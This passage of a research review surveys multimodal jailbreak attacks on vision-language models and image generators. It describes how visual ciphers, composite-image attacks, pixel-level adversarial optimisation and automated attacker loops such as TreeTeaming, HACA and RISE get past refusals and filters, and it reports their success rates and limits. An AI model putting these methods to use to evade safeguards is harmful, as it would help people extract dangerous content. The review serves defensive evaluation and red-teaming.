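| Claude Haiku 4.5, picture cipher | 45.8% | 37.2% | 13.5% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, typed cipher | 95.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, picture riddle | 25.8% | 67.8% | 5.4% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, typed riddle | 37.9% | 37.1% | 22.2% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, picture riddle | 12.4% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, typed riddle | 27.1% | 38.1% | 33.8% | 55% |

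The correction widens the gap between pictures and text for the cipher. Claude refused nearly every typed cipher but fewer than half of the picture ones, and many of the picture ciphers it didn't refuse failed only because it misread the symbols. For the riddles, the correction removes text's lead on Qwen, so typed riddles seem to have succeeded more often there because they were easier to solve. That explains only part of the lead on Claude, where typed riddles succeeded about four times as often as picture riddles before the correction and about twice as often after it.

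This correction is imperfect because the picture riddles a model solves may be the easy ones, or ones with a milder answer. A model could also recognise a harmful request and change the subject, which a judge might record as a misunderstanding. Still, the correction suggests that some of these attacks will get stronger as models get better at reading pictures, unless refusals improve too. In object replacement, the larger Qwen model refused just 1.6% of the time and misunderstood 64% of the time, so it had very little protection apart from failing to understand the requests.

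The judges also make mistakes. All three agreed on 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations. Of the 624 disagreements, the largest group (221) was over whether the model had complied or misunderstood, and only 24 were over whether it had complied or refused. The researchers used the lowest score in a tie, which guards against exaggerated success rates as long as the judges' errors are independent.

But judges can agree and still be wrong. In one published example, the hidden request was for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants under 12 months, which can cause botulism. The larger Qwen model got the riddles wrong and wrote a post telling a beekeeper about feeding honey to "the child". The published excerpt doesn't mention the child's age, which is what makes the request harmful. All three judges still rated the post as full compliance. They had seen the intended request and may have read it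 into the answer.

Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also targets in the experiment, so they sometimes graded their own answers. The scoring rules are also inconsistent, because the main text counts only full compliance as success, while an appendix on text replacement counts partial compliance too.

### Older attacks on newer models

Azulay and colleagues also reran the older attacks on their six models, with the same requests, judges and five attempts. FigStep succeeded on 45.9% of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5, more than the new visual cipher did. It reached 49.1% on the larger Qwen model but only 11.3% on the smaller one, and between 3.8% and 10.1% on GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models.

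The results were different for MM-SafetyBench's attack, which combines an illustration with printed words. It worked on 60.8% of requests against the smaller Qwen model and 44.6% against the larger one, but on only 11.5% against Claude and 6.1% against GPT-5.2. Whether an attack from 2023 is obsolete therefore depends on the model, and success rates can differ by a factor of four even between two sizes of the same model.

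In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested those four VLMs and Grok 4.1 Fast on three existing collections of image attacks in January 2026. They used a single guard model, Qwen3Guard, to judge whether each answer was safe. On the full MM-SafetyBench set of 5,040 prompts, 5% of GPT-5.2's answers were judged unsafe, compared with 10% each for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, 15% for Grok and 21% for Doubao.

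The GPT-5.2 figure matches Azulay and colleagues' single-attempt results of 3% to 7% across the three kinds of MM-SafetyBench picture. The Qwen figures don't match, as Azulay and colleagues got 29% with one attempt on the larger model and 45% with five. The two studies used different harmful requests and judges, and perhaps different versions of the model. Reported success rates for this attack on Qwen3-VL range from 10% to 61%.

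Newer attacks succeeded much more often against most of these models. Ma and colleagues tested the models on 2,738 prompts that AI models had refined in conversation with a target. Gemini 3 Pro gave unsafe answers to 38% of the prompts, Qwen3-VL to 39%, Grok to 54% and Doubao to 58%. GPT-5.2 did so for only 1.5%. A developer that tests a new model only on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench could easily get a reassuring score even if the model is vulnerable to newer attacks. These results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, which came later.

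### Splitting a request into many pieces

Simple composite inputs have become less of a problem. Ma and colleagues tested the five models on 167 inputs that each paired one image with text, and the models gave safe answers to between 87% and 98% of them. The models had more trouble with 510 prompts that were dangerous only when multiple images were combined, where safe answers ranged from 65% for Grok to 90% for GPT-5.2.

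The COMET attack, introduced in *Red-teaming the Multimodal Reasoning* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), deliberately makes the combination of text and picture more complicated. First, a language model rewrites the harmful request as a chain of neutral, textbook-like questions. The attack then moves some of the things mentioned in the questions into a generated picture, alongside irrelevant objects, and the text refers to them only by their position. Finally, it presents the result as a reasoning test with a scoring guide. The target model has to connect text and picture in several steps, none of which contains the original request.

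The COMET experiments tested nine VLMs with five attempts per request, using GPT-4.1 mini for scoring. On four models and seven categories of harm, COMET succeeded on 94–100% of requests. A standard warning to look for harmful content in the image reduced this only to 89–98%. On the other five models, with 50 requests, COMET averaged 94%, with a low of 84% on Claude Haiku 4.5. FigStep averaged 65% on the same models.

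COMET's pictures seem harmless when viewed alone. DALL-E 3, a commercial image generator with its own safeguards, drew every picture requested for COMET, but at most 8% of those requested for HIMRD, the earlier attack that divides a request between image and text. A filter that checks only the image would probably have difficulty detecting COMET.

It is less clear how much the pictures add. In a test on GPT-4.1, the full attack succeeded on 96% of requests and the text rewriting alone on 66%, so most of the attack's success did not require an image. Moving content into a picture without the rewriting succeeded on 42%, and the fake test alone on 24%. Yan and colleagues did not run the full attack with everything typed out, so the 30-point gap between the rewriting alone and the full attack could come from the pictures, the fake test or both.

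The near-perfect scores also need some caution, because the attack includes a scoring guide that describes what a detailed answer should contain, and the judge also rewards detail. Yan and colleagues say they borrowed evaluation guidance to avoid "empty jailbreaks", in which a model agrees to help but says nothing useful. This is a legitimate way to get better answers, but it also tailors them to the judge. GPT-4.1 mini was both a target and the judge. When they made the chain of questions longer, the success rate rose but the harmfulness score fell, so the extra disguise may have removed some of the harmful content.

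### From still images to video

A video is a series of images, so converting an image attack to video takes very little work. Wang, He and colleagues did this in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference), repeating each FigStep picture four times to make a short video. They also made videos with four different wordings of the same forbidden title, choosing frames that an image encoder placed close to harmless ones. They tested three open models on 2,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 160.

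On average, the still picture succeeded 25.9% of the time, the repeated frames 28.6% and the varied frames 36.4%. The varied frames did best on all five models, with the largest gain on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rate rose from 14.4% to 30.0%.

Video itself seems to have little effect. Repeating the frame is the fairest comparison because it keeps the content the same. It added under 3 points on average for FigStep and slightly lowered the average for three of the other attacks. The varied videos contain more than one wording and come with a different typed message, either of which could help without any video. Showing the four wordings side by side in a still image would have settled whether video itself helped, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

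Changing the judge had a larger effect than repeating the frames. On Qwen2.5-VL, the still FigStep pictures scored 25.7% with the main judge, LLaMA-Guard, and 36.1% with GPT-4o mini. The same change cut the lead of varied frames over repeated ones from 7.7 points to 1.9. The order of the attacks stayed the same, which was the main thing Wang and colleagues wanted to check, but a 1.9-point lead is weak evidence of a new kind of vulnerability.

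They also wrote a warning about video for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The warning cut the success rate of still FigStep pictures from 24.3% to 0.6%, and of repeated frames from 25.0% to zero. The success rate of varied frames fell only from 38.8% to 26.3%, so varying the frames may matter more against a defended model than against an undefended one.

### Does text safety training carry over to images?

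The simplest way to test the hypothesis is to change only the medium. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) sent harmful prompts to three models in seven languages, first as typed text and then as an image of a single line of black text on a white background. They did not add a list to complete or a code to decipher.

In English, putting the request in a picture made little difference. The ASR rose from 1% to 5% on GPT-4.1 mini and from 2% to 3% on Qwen2-VL, but fell from 11% to 4% on Llama 4 Scout. In Slovenian, it rose on all three models, from 2% to 21% on GPT-4.1 mini, 9% to 29% on Qwen2-VL and 5% to 22% on Llama 4 Scout. The largest rise was for Valencian on GPT-4.1 mini, from 1% to 32%. The text and picture versions used the same translations, so bad translation alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that each model could reliably refuse requests in an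 unusual language or an unusual medium, but not requests that combined the two.

MMJailBench is much larger. Wang and colleagues combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of wording them, five kinds of accompanying picture and two media for the instruction, and ran all 16,320 combinations on each of 16 models. Putting the instruction in an image did not consistently increase success. The wording had the largest effect. Pictures of identity cards and authorisation documents also helped the attacker, though they hid nothing. They presumably made the request look legitimate, which is a different weakness from being unable to recognise harm in an image. Average success rates ranged from 2% on GPT-5 to 78% on GLM-4.6V. (GPT-5 was also the judge, so its own score may be flattering.)

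Text safety training therefore has some effect on image inputs for most of these models. If it had none, plain English requests in pictures would succeed far more often than they do. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that some models refuse a request in text but accept the same request in a picture, and that it is hard to predict which requests these will be. FigStep on the early open models and the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5 are both good evidence for this, because each was compared with a closely matched typed request.

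Azulay and colleagues also examined the smaller Qwen model's internal activations, using a refusal direction like the one D'Incà and colleagues measured. Openly harmful text activated it most strongly and openly harmful images less so, which fits the hypothesis. But the replacement attacks produced much weaker activation in both text and images, so disguising the request reduced activation more than presenting it as an image did.

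Many of the other results don't show whether safety learned from text carries over to pictures. Gemini 3 Flash complied with 89% of the typed ciphers, so it had hardly any text safety to carry over. GPT-5.2 resisted most attacks in both text and pictures, but OpenAI has trained its models on harmful image requests since GPT-4V. Its good results with pictures may come from that training rather than from what it learned from text.

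Comparisons between separate text and image tests are even less useful. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a safety score of 54% against text attacks and 97% against image attacks, and the other four models also scored higher with images. The text attacks were different and probably stronger, so these scores don't show that images are safer than text.

### Checking the answer instead of the picture

All these attacks disguise the request, but the answer is usually ordinary text. Azulay and colleagues ran a small guard model, a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, on the answers to their visual cipher. It flagged most of the answers that the judges counted as successes and rarely flagged refusals. A filter this small takes little compute to run, and it doesn't need to decode the symbols.

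The plain-language summary goes further than the published test, which covers only the cipher. It says such a filter catches "the vast majority" across all four attacks, and it urges every AI lab to deploy one. There is good reason to expect similar results for the other three attacks, since their answers are also ordinary text. For composite inputs, however, the answer may look harmless unless the filter also sees the picture, as with the biscuit recipe in the peanut example.

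Refusals are also an easy test for false alarms. A filter in a real product has to let through harmless answers about crime, medicine or security, and Azulay and colleagues did not report how often theirs would block those. They point out that some of the successful attacks the filter missed may have been judging errors, in which case it did better than reported. But they didn't test an attacker who knows about the filter and asks for the answer in code as well.

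## Images altered pixel by pixel and whether they work on other models

Some attacks change an image's pixels in ways that mean nothing to a person, unlike the list in a FigStep picture, which a person can read, or a visual cipher, which a person can decode with patience. By 2023, researchers with white-box access had used such changes to defeat the refusals of several open models. These attacks are much more worrying if they also work on closed models.

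### How the optimisation works

The attacker first picks some harmful requests and a target answer for each, often just a willing opening such as "Sure, here is how to". The attacker then searches for the picture that makes those answers most likely, by choosing x from a set B to minimise

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, qᵢ)

Here x is the altered picture, qᵢ is the i-th request and yᵢ is its target answer. The term p(yᵢ | x, qᵢ) is the probability that the model gives that answer given the picture and the request, and Σᵢ sums over the requests. The loss L measures how far the model is from the target behaviour. It would be zero if the model were certain to give every target answer.

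B is the set of allowed pictures, usually those whose colour values are all within a limit ε of the original photograph's. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 lets each value change by up to 16. An attacker who doesn't care how the picture looks can drop the limit.

The search uses the same calculus as training a model, but changes the picture instead of the weights. At each step a program computes the gradient, which measures how much L would change if each colour value rose slightly. The program then shifts every value a little in the direction that lowers L and pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. It repeats this up to several thousand times.

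Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement might help, and the program has to try many of them. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4, giving the text attack 32 tokens because the model uses 32 for a picture. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss. They cautioned that better ways of searching text might narrow the gap.

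### One picture for many requests

Qi and colleagues built their picture using only 66 insulting sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general as target outputs, without any accompanying requests. They then paired the picture with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each and checked the answers by hand.

With an ordinary picture, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 50% of requests about violence and crime and 26% of requests for attacks on identity groups. A picture altered within the 16/255 limit raised these rates to 80% and 62%. The picture was optimized using insults, which don't explain how to commit a crime, so it seems to have weakened refusals in general. The effect was smaller for disinformation, which rose only from 49% to 59% under the same limit. MiniGPT-4 was also poor at refusing to begin with.

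In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2. The model complied with 4% of harmful requests when shown an unaltered photograph of the Eiffel Tower. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 raised this to 92%, compared with 82% for GCG, a text attack. A limit of 2/255 gave only 8%. Removing the limit gave 64%, apparently because the model often produced the opening words the attack was designed to produce but then didn't answer the question. The same method could also carry out prompt injections, making the model output a chosen web link or email the user's text to an attacker.

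Both teams also tried their pictures on other models. Qi and colleagues measured how often three open models produced toxic text, which is easier to elicit than an answer to a harmful request. The best picture they developed on MiniGPT-4 raised the rate from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, Vicuna. On LLaVA with Llama 2, the rate rose only from 9% to 18%.

Bailey and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the second model had to output one exact sentence. It never did, even when they optimised the picture on two models and tried it on a third. The loss on the third model fell, however, and they suggested that optimising on more models might help.

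### More than 40 models and little transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested that suggestion as part of a study of more than 40 open VLMs. They first attacked 30 models one at a time, varying the image encoder, the language model, its safety training, the starting image and the harmful examples. Every image jailbroke its source model within about 500 steps but had little or no effect on any other model.

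Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised one picture against each of three sets of eight models. Each picture jailbroke all eight models in its set but failed on every model outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. They suspect that a picture has so many adjustable values that the optimiser can exploit quirks of all eight models at once without finding a weakness that a ninth would share.

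The altered images worked on other models only when those models were near-copies of the source model. In one test, four models started from identical weights and differed only in their additional training data. A judge model scored their answers on whether they were both harmful and useful. An image built on one model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the source model scored about 88%. The effect weakened with further training on the same data. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.

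When the researchers worked on eight models closely related to the target, they got nearly the maximum score on most targets. The exception was a model whose projection module had gone through a separate first stage of training, and using eight related models did not help with that one.

Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that they had not shown transfer to be impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

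### Why text attacks transfer more easily

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation for why text jailbreaks often transfer between models but image jailbreaks fail to. They argue that language models all take the same words as input, while each VLM converts a picture into its own internal vectors. A pixel attack pushes those vectors in a direction that disables refusals in one model but probably has no useful effect in another.

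They prove this for a simple case. Suppose two networks always give identical outputs, but the second network's internal vectors are a randomly rotated version of the first's. A change to the input then affects both equally. If an attacker instead finds the most damaging change to the first network's internal vector and adds it to the second's, the average effect on the second is zero. The typical size of that effect, in either direction, is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that is a little over 1%.

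Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so their experiments are better evidence than the proof. They optimised strings of text on two VLMs at a time and tested them on 14 others from the same family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the target. Attacks also transferred when they optimised the projection module's output vectors instead of the pixels, which suggests that the projection is the main obstacle. Outsiders can't use this second method on a closed model, because they can upload images but not vectors.

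### Newer attempts, including on closed models

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most convincing evidence of transfer. Its method, UltraBreak, limits the freedom to alter pixels that Schaeffer and colleagues had blamed for poor transfer. During optimisation it randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image, so that fragile pixel patterns stop working, and it penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards answers close in meaning to the target, even if the words differ.

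Cui and colleagues optimised a single image on one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and used it for every request. The image doesn't look like an ordinary photograph. Letter-like shapes emerged in it during optimisation, and the researchers think these shapes transfer well to other models because many VLMs learn to read text.

UltraBreak also rewords the request, asking for steps and dictating the opening words of the reply, so some of its success could come from the text. Cui and colleagues therefore also tested the reworded request without the picture. The table gives the share of 315 harmful requests that succeeded on each of four open models.

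| Target model | Plain request | Reworded, no picture | Reworded, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% |

The image added nothing on LLaVA but accounted for the whole gain on Qwen2.5-VL, where the success rate was only 27% without the constraints on the pixels. GLM-4.1V comes from a different developer than the source model, so this result is transfer between unrelated models, which Schaeffer and colleagues had not achieved.

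The gains on closed models were smaller. The ASR rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests, so any one of the increases could be chance, though probably not all three. The baseline was the plain request, so the comparison doesn't show how much the picture contributed. Cui and colleagues also left out the most harmful requests, partly so that the providers wouldn't block them. All three targets are small, older models, and in tests on open models the attack transferred less well to larger ones.

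*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports bigger gains on a version of Gemini. With perturbations built on each of three open models, the attack succeeded on 45% to 50% of one set of requests, compared with 5% for a plain attack. The choice of source model made little difference, which is surprising if the altered pixels accounted for most of the attack's success. This comparison, too, is between a complete attack and a plain one.

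Pixel changes transfer to the latest closed models when the goal is to make the model describe a different picture. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, altered photographs until four open image encoders gave them nearly the same vectors as a different target picture. When each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, GPT-6 Astra described the target's content 60% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 61% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 97%. At a limit of 4/255, the attack was weak on the two OpenAI models.

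*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced an earlier version of this attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Zhao and colleagues found that it succeeded only 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's newer models seem harder to attack.

The tests with a 97% success rate on Claude did not involve forbidden requests, so the figure does not show how often altered images make Claude comply with such requests. In 2023, Bailey and colleagues had already distinguished changing what a picture appears to show from hiding instructions in it. The first kind of attack transfers to other models, probably because encoders trained on similar photographs represent objects such as dogs in roughly similar ways. There is no comparable reason to expect the same pixel pattern to suppress refusals in different models.

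The 2024 result therefore no longer holds for small open models. The evidence that jailbreaks transfer to closed models is weak and comes from older systems. None of these studies shows a pixel jailbreak built on open models getting past the refusals of a leading model from late 2026.

### JaiLIP and its publicity

*JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025), a study from Florida International University, shows how easily results on open models can sound like results on AI in general. It replaces the fixed limit on pixel changes with a penalty. The program minimises the average squared change to the pixels plus a weighted loss, so the attacker can accept a more visible change for a stronger effect, or the reverse.

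They tested two research models from 2023, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, in versions built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. The share of outputs that a classifier flagged as toxic rose from 33.7% to 69.2% on BLIP-2 and from 28.0% to 66.4% on MiniGPT-4. The older method with a fixed limit had reached 64.0% on BLIP-2, so the new one was only a modest improvement.

In the university's news article, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, Zimmerman (2026) opens by comparing the altered picture to a skeleton key for a business's AI agent. Zimmerman writes that such pictures nearly doubled the harmful responses "generated by AI models", but also names BLIP-2 and mentions open or lightly protected systems. Mia and Amini optimised a separate picture for each of their two models, whereas a skeleton key opens many locks. They did not attack a commercial system, and used GPT-5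 only to judge answers to questions about transport.

The JaiLIP picture scored 0.47 on a standard similarity scale where an identical picture scores 1, although the article also calls the pixel changes microscopic. The older method scored 0.60 with pixel changes limited to 16/255 and 0.31 with a limit of 32/255. A company that runs BLIP-2 should take the study seriously, but the study is not evidence about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

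### Testing a closed model

An outside red team can easily try images built on open models against a closed one. Any image that works is a jailbreak, but if they all fail, the team has learned very little, because resistance to such images lasts only as long as attackers don't have the closed model's weights. Schaeffer and colleagues could jailbreak every model they attacked directly, however well it resisted images built on other models.

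Altered images transferred best between near-copies of a model. Gupta and colleagues found something similar in language models without images, where attacks on the input vectors carried over well between differently fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model. Bailey and colleagues point out that many products run on open models, and a company may keep its own fine-tuned version private. A red team for such a product should assume that attackers will practise on the open original.

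The developer's own red team has the model's weights, so it can optimise pictures directly against the model and doesn't need attacks that transfer from other models. It still needs to send the pictures through the finished product, because ordinary image processing can spoil an attack. When Qi and colleagues added noise to their pictures and had an image generator clean them up, toxic output usually fell back close to its normal level. They warned that an attacker who knew about this defence might get round it. Bailey and colleagues found that some of their hijacks, optimised to work anywhere in the picture, survived heavy JPEG compression.

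Outsiders with limited time will probably do better with attacks a person can read, or with automated search that needs only the model's answers. In tests by Cui and colleagues, FigStep, which doesn't require access to any model's weights, averaged 67% on five open models, compared with 71% for UltraBreak.

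## Automated search for new attacks

Automated search uses software to revise failed jailbreaks, which a person would otherwise do by hand. An attacker model proposes a picture and a message, the target model answers, a judge model scores the answer, and the attacker model uses the score to choose its next proposal. The loop needs only black-box access, so outsiders can run it on any model whose API they can pay for.

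The systems differ in what they change between rounds. Some rewrite a single prompt until it works or the budget runs out. Others pick techniques from a fixed list and combine them. A few search over strategies, which are general descriptions of an attack, and write many different prompts from each.

### Rewriting one prompt at a time

*IDEATOR* (2024) introduced an early version of the loop for VLMs. MiniGPT-4 served as both attacker and target. In each round, the attacker analysed the target's last answer, then wrote a new message and a prompt for an image generator, which produced the accompanying picture. The search could make up to seven separate attempts of three rounds each, or 21 queries per request.

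The researchers read the answers themselves and judged the attack successful on 94 of 100 requests, after an average of 5.34 queries. Plain requests succeeded 35% of the time and MM-SafetyBench's pictures 66%, while the best white-box attack also reached 94%.

The feedback seems to have added little beyond the extra attempts. Three rounds of refining one idea worked on 68% of requests, and three fresh starts with no refinement worked on 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, though, and feedback may matter more when most attempts fail.

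The same team then used the method to build VLJailbreakBench, a fixed set of 3,654 picture-and-text samples covering 916 harmful requests. For the harder part, the team used two Gemini models to attack GPT-4o mini and kept three successful samples per request. In February 2025 these samples succeeded 46.31% of the time on GPT-4o and 19.65% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates were 8.52% and 1.09% on the easier part, which the team made by using MiniGPT-4 to attack a small open model. Success appears to depend heavily on the strength of both the attacker and the model used to develop the attacks.

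The team had selected the harder samples because they worked on GPT-4o mini, but that model gave harmful answers to only 72% of them. The rest may have failed because the model's answers vary from run to run, or because a judge scored similar answers differently.

The harder part has 2,738 samples, the same number as the set that GPT-5.2 almost always resisted in the tests by Ma and colleagues, so the two are presumably the same. The search had tuned those samples against GPT-4o mini, a much older model, so GPT-5.2's resistance to them is weak evidence of how it would do against a new search.

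### Searching for strategies

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) uses a language model to build a tree of strategies from a single example. The branches are broad ideas, such as impersonating an authority, and the leaves are specific ways to carry them out. A second model turns each leaf into pictures and text, using 11 image tools that can rotate, overlay or generate pictures. A third model checks that the result follows the strategy.

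In each round the system either refines an existing leaf or adds a new one. It refines the most successful leaf whose success rate is above a threshold

τ = max{0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1}

where N is the number of strategies so far, up to a maximum of 15. With six strategies in the tree, for example, a leaf needs a success rate above 24%. The system refines each leaf at most twice. If no leaf qualifies, the language model looks at the whole tree and proposes a strategy that differs from those already there.

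Li and colleagues tested 12 VLMs on 500 requests. TreeTeaming succeeded on 87.6% of them against GPT-4o and 61.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 3.4% and 0% for FigStep. But multimodal linkage, a hand-designed attack, succeeded on 97.8% and 60.4%. It had five tries per request, while TreeTeaming had up to five for each of its 15 strategies. TreeTeaming's clearest advantage was on weaker models such as LLaVA-1.5, where it reached 100% and multimodal linkage failed because the model couldn't decode the pictures.

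The strategies transferred between models better than the prompts did. Prompts tuned against DeepSeek-VL, an open model, succeeded on only 18.8% of requests when Li and colleagues reused them on GPT-4o. When the system kept the DeepSeek-VL strategies but wrote new prompts for GPT-4o, it succeeded on 81.6%. Some of that gap must exist because the system had several tries with the new prompts and got feedback from GPT-4o. Even so, both red teams and attackers can apparently do most of their exploring on an open model.

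Zhang, Ge and colleagues (*Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, 2026) searched over plans for whole conversations. They studied requests whose harm depends on details of a picture, for example when someone uploads a technical drawing of a weapon and asks how to assemble it. The drawing contains no hidden message for a text filter to find, and a written description of up to 512 tokens is not enough to answer the question. They collected 440 such pairs of requests and pictures.

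Their planner is a small open VLM that writes the entire plan in advance, for up to ten turns. The plan includes a role to play, the messages to send and the parts of the picture to crop or blur. To train the planner, they had it write four plans for a request, ran each against the target and scored the results. Training then made a plan more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

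where R is the plan's reward. The reward gives credit for harmful content and for progress towards it, and subtracts points for long conversations and for drifting off the subject.

The planner learned little without partial credit. When trained with a reward only for complete success, it succeeded on 10.3% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 9.7% untrained, because full jailbreaks were too rare to give it much to learn from. Grading partial successes raised the rate to 25.3%, and the full reward raised it to 46.3%.

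On 320 test requests, the trained planner also succeeded 43.8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.8% against GPT-5. The best existing method scored 24.4% on Claude, 15.9% on Gemini and 3.1% on GPT-5. The planner had the same ten-turn limit as one of the rival methods, but that limit doesn't count training, which took 3,200 practice conversations per target (four plans for each of 80 requests, repeated over ten passes). A planner trained only against an open Qwen model still succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude.

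Commercial models did not work as planners. GPT-5 refused to write a plan for any of the 320 requests, so safety training at least pushes automated attackers towards weaker, open models.

### Recombining published techniques

In August 2026 a team at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, described a system that combines techniques from published attacks instead of inventing new strategies. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling and Combination*, broke those attacks down into 30 basic techniques. They sorted these into six groups of five, by whether they apply to the text or the picture and whether they change its layout, meaning or encoding. For each request, a language model picks one technique from each group, so there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations. Other models then write the message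 and draw the picture.

One of the techniques is object replacement, which Azulay and colleagues had published a few months earlier. The planner selected it 628 times against GPT-5 but never selected FigStep's method of showing words as an image.

The system, called HACA, had up to ten queries for each of 350 requests. It succeeded on 97.7% of them against both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged 95.5% over five models. IDEATOR, the best of the older methods, scored 64.6% on GPT-5 with the same limit. HACA needed 1.9 queries on average against GPT-5.

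How the techniques are chosen seems to matter less than having them available. On 50 requests about illegal activities, choosing techniques at random succeeded against GPT-5 on 94%, while the planner succeeded on 100%, a difference of three requests. The planner also needed fewer queries than random selection, which averaged 3.24. Text techniques alone also reached 94%, while picture techniques alone reached 24%. The picture-only test put pictures at a disadvantage, because the typed message still stated the harmful request openly. Even so, these results mean HACA's score on GPT-5 is mostly evidence about text jailbreaks.

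The score is also hard to reconcile with the 13.8% that Zhang and colleagues got on GPT-5. The two teams used different requests and judges, and their results differed even before any search began, with plain requests succeeding 7.7% of the time in the ByteDance tests and 0.6% in the other study.

### Evolving strategies against image generators

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at the AI company White Circle attacked commercial image generators, where successes are much rarer. Their system attacks using only text.

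A strategy in RISE is a set of written instructions for turning a harmless-looking scenario into prompts. An open language model with its refusals removed writes both the strategies and the prompts. The search runs 16 separate populations of strategies, which the researchers call islands. On each island it picks a parent strategy, shows the language model how its recent prompts scored, and asks for an improved version. The chance of picking a strategy is proportional to

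σ(10 × (F − median F)) / (1 + n)

where F is the strategy's fitness, n is how often the search has already picked it, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The search therefore favours good strategies but moves on from overused ones. Now and then it copies a strategy from one island to another, and a shared notebook records what has worked.

A strategy's fitness is the average score of its three best prompts. Averaging over all its prompts would mostly reward strategies that avoid being blocked, because nearly all prompts fail. In a smaller test on an open image generator behind a strict filter, scoring strategies by the average of all their prompts cut the success rate from 2.87% to 0.92%.

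After 2,500 images, the system freezes its five best strategies and uses them to write new prompts, which it tests with another 1,500 images. It tries each prompt three times and counts the prompt as a success if any try produces a forbidden image.

Team members labelled about 1,300 images as harmless, borderline or explicit to calibrate the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted only the explicit ones as violations. They wrote strict criteria for the judge, revised them after it made mistakes in pilot runs, and then froze them. For nudity in DALL·E 3 images, people agreed with 67% of Gemini's flags, and Gemini caught 70% of the real violations. NudeNet, a detector common in earlier studies, was equally precise but caught only 8%.

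On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labellers scored 0.46 to 0.57 on nudity and only 0.24 on hate. They were also judging their own system and its rivals, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the exercise.

The table gives the share of prompts that produced a forbidden picture, with Gemini's uncorrected figure in brackets. The team checked Gemini's positives by hand for nudity and for self-injury on DALL·E 3. For the other figures, they multiplied Gemini's rate by the share that people confirmed in a sample of flagged images. The nudity figures come from the second stage, which used the frozen strategies.

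| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% (24.4%) | 9.5% (15.8%) | 3.3% (5.1%) |
| Self-injury | 0.9% (1.8%) | 47.0% (50.5%) | 11.2% (14.3%) |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% (10.1%) | 20.9% (54.9%) | 19.1% (38.1%) |
| Hate | 32.9% (69.9%) | 21.3% (33.6%) | 31.0% (51.7%) |
| Suicide | 10.1% (21.4%) | 9.0% (15.0%) | 7.4% (12.3%) |

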